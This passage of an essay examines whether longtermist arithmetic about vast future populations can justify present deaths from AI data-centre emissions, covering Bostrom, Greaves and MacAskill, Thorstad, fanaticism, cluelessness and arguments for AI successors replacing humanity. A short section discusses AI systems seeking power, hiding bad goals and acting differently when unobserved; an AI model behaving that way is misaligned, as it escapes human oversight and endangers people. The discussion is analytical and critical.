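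The argument assumes that the future could hold vastly more lives than the present does, that those lives count as much as ours, that what people do now can change the chance that those lives ever exist, and that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value. In June 2026 the historian Roland Wenzlhuemer, in *Dreaming in millennia*, complained that this arithmetic "reduces every near-term intervention to insignificance". He is right for some of the numbers that philosophers have used, but not for others.

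### How many lives?

Bostrom's most modest estimate assumes that nobody leaves Earth. In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he supposed that the planet stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at a time. If each of them lives for a century, the sum is

1,000,000,000 years × 1,000,000,000 people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

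That is a one followed by 16 zeros, or more than a million future people for everyone alive today.

The larger estimates add space travel and computers. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked through the case of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars. He took a speculative design for a computer that draws on the whole output of a star and performs 10⁴² operations a second, and assumed that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. That leaves room for 10³⁸ minds at once. With biological humans only, at ten billion to a star, the figure is 10²³. By 2013 he was giving 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, as a lower bound on what an advanced civilisation could produce over its whole history. (Whether simulated lives would be worth anything is a separate question.)

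In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used a wider range of scenarios. Humans who stay on Earth and last a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, would number 10¹⁴. Digital minds across the Milky Way would number 10⁴⁵. The biggest scenario accounts for most of the expected number of lives even when it is very unlikely. Giving biological humans just a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill chose 10²⁴ as their main estimate and repeated their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for sceptical readers.

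A 50% chance that humanity dies out tomorrow only halves the expected number of future people, which leaves it enormous. A risk that returns every century lowers the number far more, because it compounds. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six over the next hundred years. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to last about 550 more years, with some 55 billion people living in that time. The enormous numbers therefore depend on the risk falling to almost nothing fairly soon and staying there. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose work Wenzlhuemer cites, examined the usual reasons for expecting this, such as growing wisdom and settlement in space, and found none of them convincing.

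### Counting people equally

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens "does not depend on when it happens". Most people who worry about AI's emissions already accept this. In the estimate of 22,900 deaths, a heatwave death in 2090 counts as much as one in 2030. It would be strange to count everyone equally until 2100 but not afterwards.

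Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails if future wellbeing is discounted at even a modest rate. At 1% a year, the next century would contain 63% of all the value in an endless future with a constant population, and events in the year 3000 would count for little. Greaves and MacAskill also report that almost all philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38% favoured a rate at or near zero.

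The arithmetic depends on more than giving future people equal weight. It also requires something like the total view, on which it is a loss when people never come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill offer an argument that avoids this requirement. If a badly designed superintelligence, or a dictator with a well-designed one, took permanent control, a huge population might still exist but live worse lives. On several person-affecting views that would be a disaster, since many people would exist either way. This argument gives a reason to care about how the future goes, but not to want as many people in it as possible.

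### What a hundred dollars buys

A vast future matters to a decision only if someone can influence that future. Most effects fade over time, so Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions such as extinction that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world is in them. If an action now makes such a state more or less likely, its effects won't fade.

They then compare ways of spending money. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The other rows in this table show how many lives, or the equivalent in value, they expect $100 to add to the far future.

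| What the $100 pays for | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The bottom row assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Together these give a one-in-100,000 chance of success for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for $100. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard evidence for these guesses, though they think they are cautious. AI safety is the only option that beats the nets in the right-hand column, so for a reader who expects humans to remain on Earth for a million years, the case for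 strong longtermism depends on the row with the least data.

Greaves and MacAskill's calculations are about donations, not spending on data centres. They asked where a donation would do the most good when hardly anyone was funding safety work (the one big foundation in the field was spending under $30 million a year). They call this neglect crucial to their argument, and say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and reach no firm conclusion about anything stronger.

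People also tend to overlook a condition in Greaves and MacAskill's formal argument, which compares the best near-term benefits with the best far-future benefits available "without net near-future harm". A company couldn't use this argument to excuse a project that does net harm in the near term, though a data centre that sickened a few hundred people and helped millions might still meet the condition.

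### The line about the first thousand years

The September 2019 draft of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* says that "in the first instance" one can often "simply ignore" an action's effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Critics seized on this advice. The 2020 essay *against longtermism* left out the hedge "in the first instance" and described the view as a philosophy on which one should simply ignore short-term consequences.

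The June 2021 version omits the line and the remark about tie-breakers. The Global Priorities Institute (2021), which published both versions, announced a revised definition and new sections on cluelessness and fanaticism, but gave no reason for cutting the line. Greaves and MacAskill replaced it with something close to the opposite assurance. They write that they do not believe the near-term benefits on offer are "small in any absolute sense", only that far-future benefits are many times larger.

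The new version changes the tone more than the doctrine. Where strong longtermism holds, it still allows people to find the best options by looking first at far-future effects alone. A summary on a forum for effective altruists, *the case for strong longtermism june 2021 update*, describes the new definition as doing "pretty much the same job" as the old one. But the definition now covers only "the most important decision situations", which Greaves and MacAskill take to be how to spend money when any cause is eligible and which career to choose. They consider it possible, but "far from obvious", that far-future effects also dominate narrower government decisions. Whether to require filters on a gas turbine is one such decision. A version of the paper has since appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad that also includes work by critics.

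### 22,900 deaths against 10¹⁶ lives

Suppose that the 60 data centres run for a year, that the emissions eventually kill 22,900 people, and that the computing done there makes a good future slightly more likely. How much more likely would it have to be for the gain to equal the loss? With Bostrom's modest estimate, the answer is

22,900 ÷ 10¹⁶ ≈ 0.0000000000023,

or 2.3 in a trillion. That is roughly the chance of tossing a coin and getting heads 39 times in a row. With his larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, the change needed is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is more like 158 heads in a row.

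Counting more deaths would barely change the result. Ordinary air pollution connected with AI could cause up to 1,300 early deaths a year in the United States by 2030, according to Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*. Adding all 1,300 to the 22,900 raises the result from 2.3 to 2.4 in a trillion.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that, even if his largest estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own inputs give 10³⁰, so he seems to have made an arithmetic error that understated his case by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, and neither would overstating the figure by the same factor.

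An argument this insensitive to its inputs should make people nervous, and many philosophers doubt that such tiny probabilities should guide anyone. A simpler problem for a defender of the data centres is that no experiment or forecast could detect a change of 2.3 in a trillion, so nobody can check that the computing provides one. Longtermists don't have to argue this way. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* suggests that good policies, such as strong arms control, might cut existential risk by 1 to 10%, and people can at least debate whether those policies would work.

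### When the harm reaches the future too

Suppose instead that the data centres make a good future 2.3 in a trillion *less* likely. The expected loss is then

22,900 + (0.0000000000023 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 45,800 lives.

A present harm that also lowers the chance of a good future counts twice, once for the deaths now and once for the expected loss of future value. For the same change in probability, a larger future makes the second loss larger, until the deaths now are a trivial part of the total. Someone who accepts this arithmetic has to judge harms by their distant effects, which is different from assuming they have no such effects.

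Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at one in a thousand, which gives some reason to think the distant effects of emissions are bad. At today's rate, the world will emit about 4.2 trillion tonnes of CO2 in that time, and a year's emissions from the 60 data centres would be about one part in 41,000 of the total. If each tonne carries an equal share of the risk, those emissions reduce the chance of a good future by about 2.4 in 100 million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected loss is about 240 million lives, roughly 10,000 times the original death toll.

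This calculation is crude, because Ord's figure is a personal judgement and the risk might rise steeply after a certain amount of warming instead of evenly with each tonne. But the calculation uses a leading longtermist's number and makes the pollution look enormously more important.

The data centres' effect on AI could be even larger. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times his estimate for climate change. If a year of computing at these sites raised or lowered the AI risk by one part in a million, the effect would be about four times as large as the climate effect. Nobody knows whether the computing would raise or lower the risk, because the same chips can train a more dangerous model or test whether an existing one is safe. Someone who believed the arithmetic would probably worry about the data centres more than the people living nearby do, and would want to know what the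 chips were for before approving construction.

A filter on a turbine is a much easier case because it has no obvious effect on whether AI goes well. Greaves and MacAskill accept that in many everyday choices the unforeseeable distant effects plausibly cancel out, since they are as likely to be good as bad, and that people can then decide based on the effects they can foresee. Here, the foreseeable effect is on the lungs of the people who live nearby.

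### Ten million years of delay

Accelerationists often treat the size of the future as a reason to hurry. Read alone, the first half of *Astronomical Waste* seems to support them, and even to suggest that nothing matters more than speed. Stars are burning with nobody using their energy, and Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for about 10²⁹ simulated lives, or more than ten trillion biological ones.

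Bostrom then says that "the true lesson is a different one", because a delay loses a small slice of the future and extinction loses all of it. His comparison takes only a few lines to derive. Let T be the number of years the future will last if all goes well, with each year equally valuable, and let P be the chance that all goes well. Waiting D years shortens the good future to T − D. If the wait also raises the chance of success by Δ, it is worthwhile when

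(P + Δ)(T − D) > PT, which simplifies to D < ΔT ÷ (P + Δ).

Suppose the future lasts a billion years and a delay raises the chance of success by one percentage point, so Δ is 0.01. If that gain makes success certain, the longest delay worth accepting is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million years. If it only brings the chance up to 50%, the limit is twenty million years. This is why Bostrom says that one percentage point is worth "over 10 million years".

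By the same formula, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by more than about one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that someone who holds the total view should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

Persistent risk weakens this conclusion too. If humanity can expect only 550 more years, a percentage point of survival is worth about five and a half years of delay. That could still justify a fairly long pause, but a year's wait would need to raise the chance of survival by nearly a fifth of a percentage point.

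### What an accelerationist can still say

On the total view, a delay that doesn't improve safety only loses value. If a permit is held up for a year and nobody learns anything about AI in the meantime, the accelerationist can fairly object that the delay wasted the resources of stars. Someone who wants a pause therefore has to explain how people would use the time. Reducing existential risk by one in a billion is a very low bar, but a pause could fail to do even that, or could increase the risk by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

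A better reply is that waiting is itself dangerous. Subtracting Ord's one in ten for AI from his one in six for all existential risks leaves about one in fifteen per century, or 0.07% a year, from engineered diseases, nuclear war and everything else. If advanced AI would end those risks, each year without it lowers the chance of survival by 0.07 percentage points. That is several hundred thousand times the loss from wasted starlight, and a pause would have to reduce the danger from AI by more than 0.07 percentage points for each year of delay to be worthwhile.

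This is a serious argument, but it is about safety and could easily favour the other side. With Ord's numbers, a year of research that reduced the risk from AI by one part in 150 would break even. AI may also increase some other dangers, since a system that can design a vaccine may be able to help design a virus. An accelerationist who argues this way has accepted that the odds of survival matter far more than the date of arrival, and so needs evidence about those odds.

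Faster technological progress looks more attractive to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Bostrom points out that such a person wants those people to live long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation, and old age is killing them. If technology might let people live for billions of years, even a 1% chance of surviving to benefit from it would be astronomically valuable, so someone with this view might accept some extra risk of extinction to get the technology sooner.

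People killed by a data centre also lose their chance of winning this prize. Suppose that the 22,900 victims are people alive now, and that everyone on Earth has the same chance of reaching this future. For the other 8.2 billion to gain as much as the victims lose, the data centres would have to raise everybody's chance by about three parts in a million, say from 1% to 1.000003%. The increase in this example is about 12,000 times the one that was enough with 10¹⁶ future lives. A larger prize wouldn't reduce the required increase, because it would make each death a larger loss by the same factor.

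## Can a tiny chance of enormous value settle what to do now?

If 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, a year of computing that eventually kills 22,900 people breaks even if it raises the chance of a good future by 2.3 in a trillion. Anyone who relies on that figure has to believe that humanity has a decent chance of lasting that long, that a change too small to detect deserves full weight, and that the computing makes the future better rather than worse. Philosophers have disputed all three beliefs. Some objections are much stronger than others, and most also count against work to reduce existential risk.

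### A future that keeps nearly ending

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that existential risk will soon fall, starts *High risk, low reward* with a very simple model. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity then has a 1 − r chance of getting through this century, a (1 − r)² chance of getting through two, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

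v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If r is 20%, a little above Ord's estimate of one in six, that comes to 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four centuries' worth of value. If r is 0.1%, it comes to 999 centuries' worth.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything later, which adds up to v ÷ r. So the gain is

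fr × (v ÷ r) = fv.

Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the expected value of the future from 4 centuries to 4.1. Eliminating that risk would raise it to 5.

Because r has dropped out, halving the risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of a tenth of a point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only six months when it is 20%, because people who escape one catastrophe in a very dangerous world will probably meet another soon. In this model, high risk therefore weakens the case for making existential risk the top priority, although many longtermists cite it as a reason to do so.

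It also makes the data centres harder to justify. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. To make up for 22,900 deaths, the data centres would have to raise the chance of survival by one in 2.2 million, which is 200,000 times the increase needed if 10¹⁶ lives were at stake. They might conceivably do that, but their owners would have to give some reason to think so.

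Thorstad then tries assumptions that favour longtermists. If settlers spread through space in all directions, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. On that assumption, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would gain about 60 centuries, and the same proportional cut to a 0.02% risk would gain 75 billion. The gain is so much larger at the lower risk because a huge future adds little to the sum unless humanity is likely to reach it.

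### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists mostly reply that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this view, the risk will drop if humanity survives the period. Thorstad accepts that this could support the astronomical estimates, but only if the perils end soon and the risk afterwards is extremely low.

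Suppose the risk stays at 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but its formula and table both give 16.) If the 20% risk lasts twenty centuries instead, the gain is 0.4 centuries. Bostrom's billion years on Earth would require a risk of about one in ten million per century, two million times lower than 20%.

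Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either of theirs does, and the risk has to fall by a factor far greater than seven. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 for the next century, and a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome a small colony on Mars.

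Thorstad has more respect for Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also depends on societies spending their money optimally, which they have not done so far.

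Thorstad leaves out the argument that accelerationists need most, which is that AI itself will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single power that can manage every risk. He says in a note that the question is too big for his paper. Such a power would have to be close to infallible for millions of years. It would also look a lot like the permanent world government that Caplan feared, so anyone who relies on this argument has to account for the risk of tyranny.

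Still, it is hard to be certain that the danger will last. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a 0.1% chance that the danger passes and 10¹⁶ lives follow is worth 10¹³ lives in expectation. The data centres would then break even at 2.3 in a billion.

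Uncertainty about the extinction risk has a similar effect, even if the risk itself never falls. The reply notes that Stern assumed a risk of 0.1% a year and that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity would last about 1,000 more years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should expect 5,500 years, about three times the expected lifespan at the midpoint of the two rates.

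Thorstad's model therefore weakens the dismissal argument without defeating it. It does the same to the longtermist case for reducing existential risk, but that work can also be justified without counting future generations. If the risk of extinction this century really is 20%, reducing it to 18% would save about 164 million of the people alive today, on average, which is enough to justify spending a lot of money.

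### How good are the risk estimates?

All of this depends on r, and the evidence for any particular value of r is thin. Ord's one in six is a personal judgement. Another popular figure, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, is the median answer in an informal survey of 19 people at a 2008 conference in Oxford. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 1%. The two groups' estimates did not converge after a long exchange of arguments.

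Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a leading argument for high estimates of the risk from AI. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will tend to seek it and may take it from humanity. Thorstad accepts that power is useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to establish an existential risk, one must show that many AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

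Thorstad thinks the examples so far fall well short of that. In one, researchers trained a simple program to open chests with keys, and it learned to hoard the keys. He also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That test is weak evidence, since a chatbot can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when working by itself. Thorstad mentions that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. Even if he is right that this argument fails to establish a high risk, the risk could still be high. His criticism makes haste look safer, which an accelerationist may welcome, but it gives no reason to think haste does any good. And if AI is less dangerous, spending on AI safety does less to reduce risk.

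### Pascal's mugging

A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. You don't believe him, but you can't be completely sure he is lying. If you give him a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, his offer is worth a thousand happy days on average, and you should hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is lower, he can promise more days.

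In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Petra Kosonen describes in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a mugger promises you an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. It is an example of fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something good enough outweighs any certain, ordinary good. Somebody who defends a data centre by citing 10⁵² future lives is in much the same position as the mugger, because nobody can check the promise and it is easy to make a bigger one. One sensible answer to both is that a promise gets less believable as it gets bigger. That helps only if the probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows, which is hard to prove.

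Fanaticism still has serious defenders. In *Summary*, an outline of Hayden Wilkinson's work, Harris asks the reader which of two charities should receive £1,500. One hands out mosquito nets and would probably save a life with the money. The other wants to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. This is probably physically impossible, but the donation's expected value is much higher. Most people would choose the nets. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that a rule strong enough to guarantee that choice causes worse problems in other cases.

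Most people would swap a sure way of saving 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving a million. They would probably also give up one per cent of that chance to save a billion, and then one per cent of what remained to save a trillion. Each swap looks sensible, but after 2,666 of them the chance of saving anybody is 2.3 in a trillion.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas find three ways to respond, all unpleasant. You can accept every swap and the long shot at the end, which they call recklessness. You can refuse at some point, which they call timidity, but then you turn down a prize, however large, to avoid a slight extra risk. Or you can accept each swap and still prefer the original 1,000 lives to the final gamble, which makes your preferences circular.

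Timidity also has a stranger problem. A common way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra lives count for less as the total approaches it. But then the value of saving a billion people depends on how many good lives there have already been. Wilkinson points out that a decision today could depend on events in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect, so a donor might have to learn about them before choosing a charity.

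Reckless people have to accept things that are at least as odd. They would give up a guaranteed good future lasting hundreds of millions of years for a one-in-a-googol chance of a sufficiently better one, with extinction otherwise. (A googol is a one followed by a hundred zeros.) They also face a problem with a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game saves two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A player who maximises expected lives would therefore give up any prize the game could deliver for another go.

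### Ignoring small chances

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended treating very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested in a letter of 1714. This rule defeats the mugger's argument, but someone has to choose the threshold. The data centres' probability of 2.3 in a trillion would be ignored if the threshold were one in a billion but counted in full if it were one in a quadrillion.

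Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also hide present harms. By Bressler's central estimate, one person's yearly chatbot questions cause about 0.0000003 deaths. If a billion people each ignored risks below one in a million, they would all ignore this harm, even though their questions would together cause about 300 deaths a year.

Monton's rule often doesn't apply to existential risk, because efforts to reduce that risk usually make a small change to a large probability. If humanity has a 50% chance of a good future and somebody raises it to 50.0001%, neither outcome is improbable enough to ignore. A stricter rule could ignore small *changes* in probability, but a government following it would always choose to save one life for certain over raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. If it faced that choice a million times, humanity's chance of survival could end up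 at zero instead of 100%, and the million people it had saved would soon die with everyone else.

Kosonen concludes that people who ignore tiny probabilities should still be longtermists. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports a more everyday reply from Greaves and MacAskill. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody calls a person fanatical for wearing a seatbelt or a helmet. Greaves and MacAskill think society can change the far future with probabilities well above that. This is a fair defence of, say, a national programme against engineered diseases, but not of the data centres, whose 2.3-in-a-trillion chance is over 400,000 times smaller than the cyclist's risk.

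Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that people can keep their ordinary reluctance to chase tiny chances, because the hardest problems for moderates are problems for fanatics too. His co-editors on *Essays on Longtermism* reflect how unsettled the debate is. Greaves helped write the standard case for strong longtermism, and Thorstad is one of its main critics.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, also takes a middle position. He argues that a range of attitudes to extreme gambles can be rational, and that only the most thorough forms of fanaticism and of its opposite are irrational. But any reasonable theory has to prefer some long shots to safer options, because people are hugely unsure how much good and bad the world contains apart from anything they do, including how well every past human and animal lived. Once the comparison includes that uncertainty, a long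 shot with a higher expected value can offer at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some.

Roughly, this happens when the long shot's probability is greater than the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. If the spread is worth a trillion lives, a long shot needs a probability above 23 in a billion to outweigh a sure benefit of 22,900 lives. The data centres' probability is too low by a factor of 10,000, so turning down the bargain is not irrational. Tarsney thinks well-chosen donations to reduce existential risk probably pass the test.

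The objection from fanaticism therefore defeats any version of the dismissal argument that says reason *requires* people to accept such a bargain. It is especially damaging to versions whose calculations depend on 10⁵² future lives. The objection would no longer apply if somebody could show that the data centres cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand.

### How influence fades

Nobody can do these sums without knowing whether the distant effects are good or bad. In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished two ways of not knowing, which she called simple and complex cluelessness.

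When a driver stops to let a pedestrian cross, the delay changes when several people get home, perhaps which children they conceive, and eventually who is alive in the year 3000. One of those people might be a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely if the driver doesn't stop. These possibilities cancel, so the driver can go by the effects he can foresee. This is called simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria affects population growth, which could help or harm later generations in many ways. Those reasons are very unlikely to cancel exactly.

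The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no rational person would be guided by a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests whether that is too pessimistic. He considers attempts to move the world into a better state that would persist. The improvement has to be important and achievable, and the worse state also has to be one that would persist if nobody acted, because otherwise the problem would soon correct itself.

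Let p be the amount by which an act raises the chance of the better state, and let r now be the yearly chance that some later event wipes out the difference. The share of the effect that survives after t years is about e^(−rt). At 0.1% a year, 37% of it is left after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000. If the world stays on Earth with a constant value of v per year, the act is worth

p × v ÷ r.

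If humanity spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and so does the value at stake. The sum is then proportional to p × 6 ÷ r⁴, so halving r multiplies the sum by 16.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, while work on existential risk would, on a cautious guess, raise the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. The comparison depends on r, the yearly chance that some later event cancels the effect of the spending. According to the notes to the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the existential risk work has the higher expected value in the space model if r is below about 0.0135% a year. At that rate, an effect has a half-life of about 5,100 years, longer than any government has lasted. Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six per century, is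 equivalent to 0.18% a year, about 13 times that threshold. If ten billion people stay on Earth instead, r has to be below about two in 100 million a year.

But nobody knows r, and when the value is averaged over different guesses, the lowest guesses contribute the most. Even a one-in-ten chance that r is ten times lower than expected adds about a thousand times the original value. Tarsney therefore concludes that the longtermist option does well for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minute probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Otherwise, the case may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious. His model weakens the dismissal argument in much the same way as Thorstad's does, and anyone who tries to restore the large numbers by averaging faces the problem of fanaticism again.

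### One data centre, a year early

Suppose a company can open a large AI data centre next year if it uses gas turbines, or a year later if it waits for a grid connection. Does opening sooner make the far future better or worse?

If the same computing would arrive a year later anyway, getting it early soon makes little difference, unless the head start changes something that lasts, such as whether humanity survives or who controls the most powerful AI.

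In his chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, outlined in *Summary thread*, Ord considers the value of bringing progress forward. He pictures a graph of how well humanity is doing over time, where the area under the line is the total value of the future. If everything happens a year earlier but humanity ends on the same date, the future loses a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level. If the end also comes a year earlier, the future loses the year at today's level and gains nothing. Building data centres faster would not change when the sun dies, but it might bring forward a disaster caused by AI.

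Building AI sooner might help by ending other dangers, or by helping people settle space before more galaxies drift out of reach. Aschenbrenner's model implies that faster growth shortens the time of perils. But building sooner could also do harm, because safety researchers would have less time and rival companies might hurry to catch up. Greaves and Tarsney add that faster growth could increase the risk if the outcome depends on the values of whoever is dominant when very capable AI arrives and those values tend to improve over time. They find it unclear whether growth raises or lowers existential risk on balance.

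The deaths might also do long-term harm. In another chapter of the collection, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden point out that a population may never recover from a disaster. If it didn't, 22,900 deaths among 8.2 billion people would remove the same small share of all later lives, or 28 billion out of 10¹⁶. That figure is probably far too high, since heat mostly kills old people, who will have no more children. But the calculation shows how easily someone on either side of the argument can reach a huge number.

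This is complex cluelessness. Suppose a careful person can't rule out that opening the data centre early would lower the chance of a good future by as much as one in a billion, or raise it by as much. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected effect could be anything from ten million lives lost to ten million gained. The argument for dismissing present harms works only if opening early makes the far future better in expectation. Nobody can show that it does, so the argument fails for a decision like this one.

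Subtracting the 22,900 deaths barely moves either end of that range, so they don't necessarily settle the matter. Many people would base the decision on the known deaths when everything else is guesswork. That seems reasonable, but someone who gives the far future full weight may disagree. Choosing whether to fit filters to the turbines is much easier, because it involves only simple cluelessness.

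People who work on existential risk also face cluelessness. Research into AI safety might make AI more useful and so speed up its development, and Ord is wary of research into deflecting asteroids. But Greaves and Tarsney think extinction is easier to reason about than most distant outcomes because it is permanent. The safest projects are probably those worth doing for their present benefits alone. For example, health systems in more than half of the world's countries fall short of the minimum international standards for detecting and containing outbreaks. A laboratory that spots a new disease early might prevent a catastrophe, and it would also help this year's patients.

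## Would a future of AI successors be valuable, and to whom?

Most of the minds in the largest estimates of the future are digital. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could support a thousand trillion times as many simulated people as biological ones. If those digital minds felt nothing, or had miserable lives, most of the value that makes 22,900 deaths look small would not exist. Successionists expect such minds to live well, and think people should let them take over.

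### The case for stepping aside

In his essays, Faggella says a worthy successor must above all be conscious, so that somebody is there to enjoy the future, and must keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He calls these growing powers "potentia", a term that is hard to define. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026), who once held a similar view, says that, as far as he can tell, it means "the spark of life".

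Faggella considers a preference for humans parochial. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the eternal locus of all moral value and volition" will not be opposable thumbs. He has a point, because if you found out that your oldest friend had always had a silicon brain, you would hardly decide that her grief when her mother died had never mattered.

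The philosopher Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes the case most carefully. Shiller assumes that people will one day be able to build minds with any morally important feature they like, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that leaving out human failings will be fairly easy. We age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy.

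Shiller's main moral premise is that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. His example is global warming. Most people think it wrong to make future people much worse off for a small gain of our own, even though different people would be born under a different policy. Shiller argues that, if so, it is hard to explain why we would have no similar reason to make future people much better off. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures might get far more good life out of them than we do. He concludes that once we can build such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to them.

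Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having children. He suggests that humanity could die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the one before. He gives no rate, but if every couple had one child, the population would halve with each generation and fall from 8.2 billion to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller would even accept keeping a few small human communities for the sake of diversity.

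He has good answers to some obvious objections. Hardship may give a life meaning, but evolution is unlikely to have hit on the ideal amount by luck, and designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount suits them. Medicine might improve humans instead, but our bodies are hard to repair, and feeding them would still take a lot of farmland.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that our failings will be easy to leave out. Language models learn from what people have written and then from what people approve of, which is how chatbots learned to flatter. The human spirit may live on in AI systems trained on human text, as the researcher told Samuel, but that text also contains our vices.

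It is also doubtful that people would lose little. Someone who had hoped for grandchildren would lose one of the main things they wanted from life. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But he admits that readers may treat his argument as a *reductio* and decide that one of its assumptions must be wrong because the conclusion is so hard to accept.

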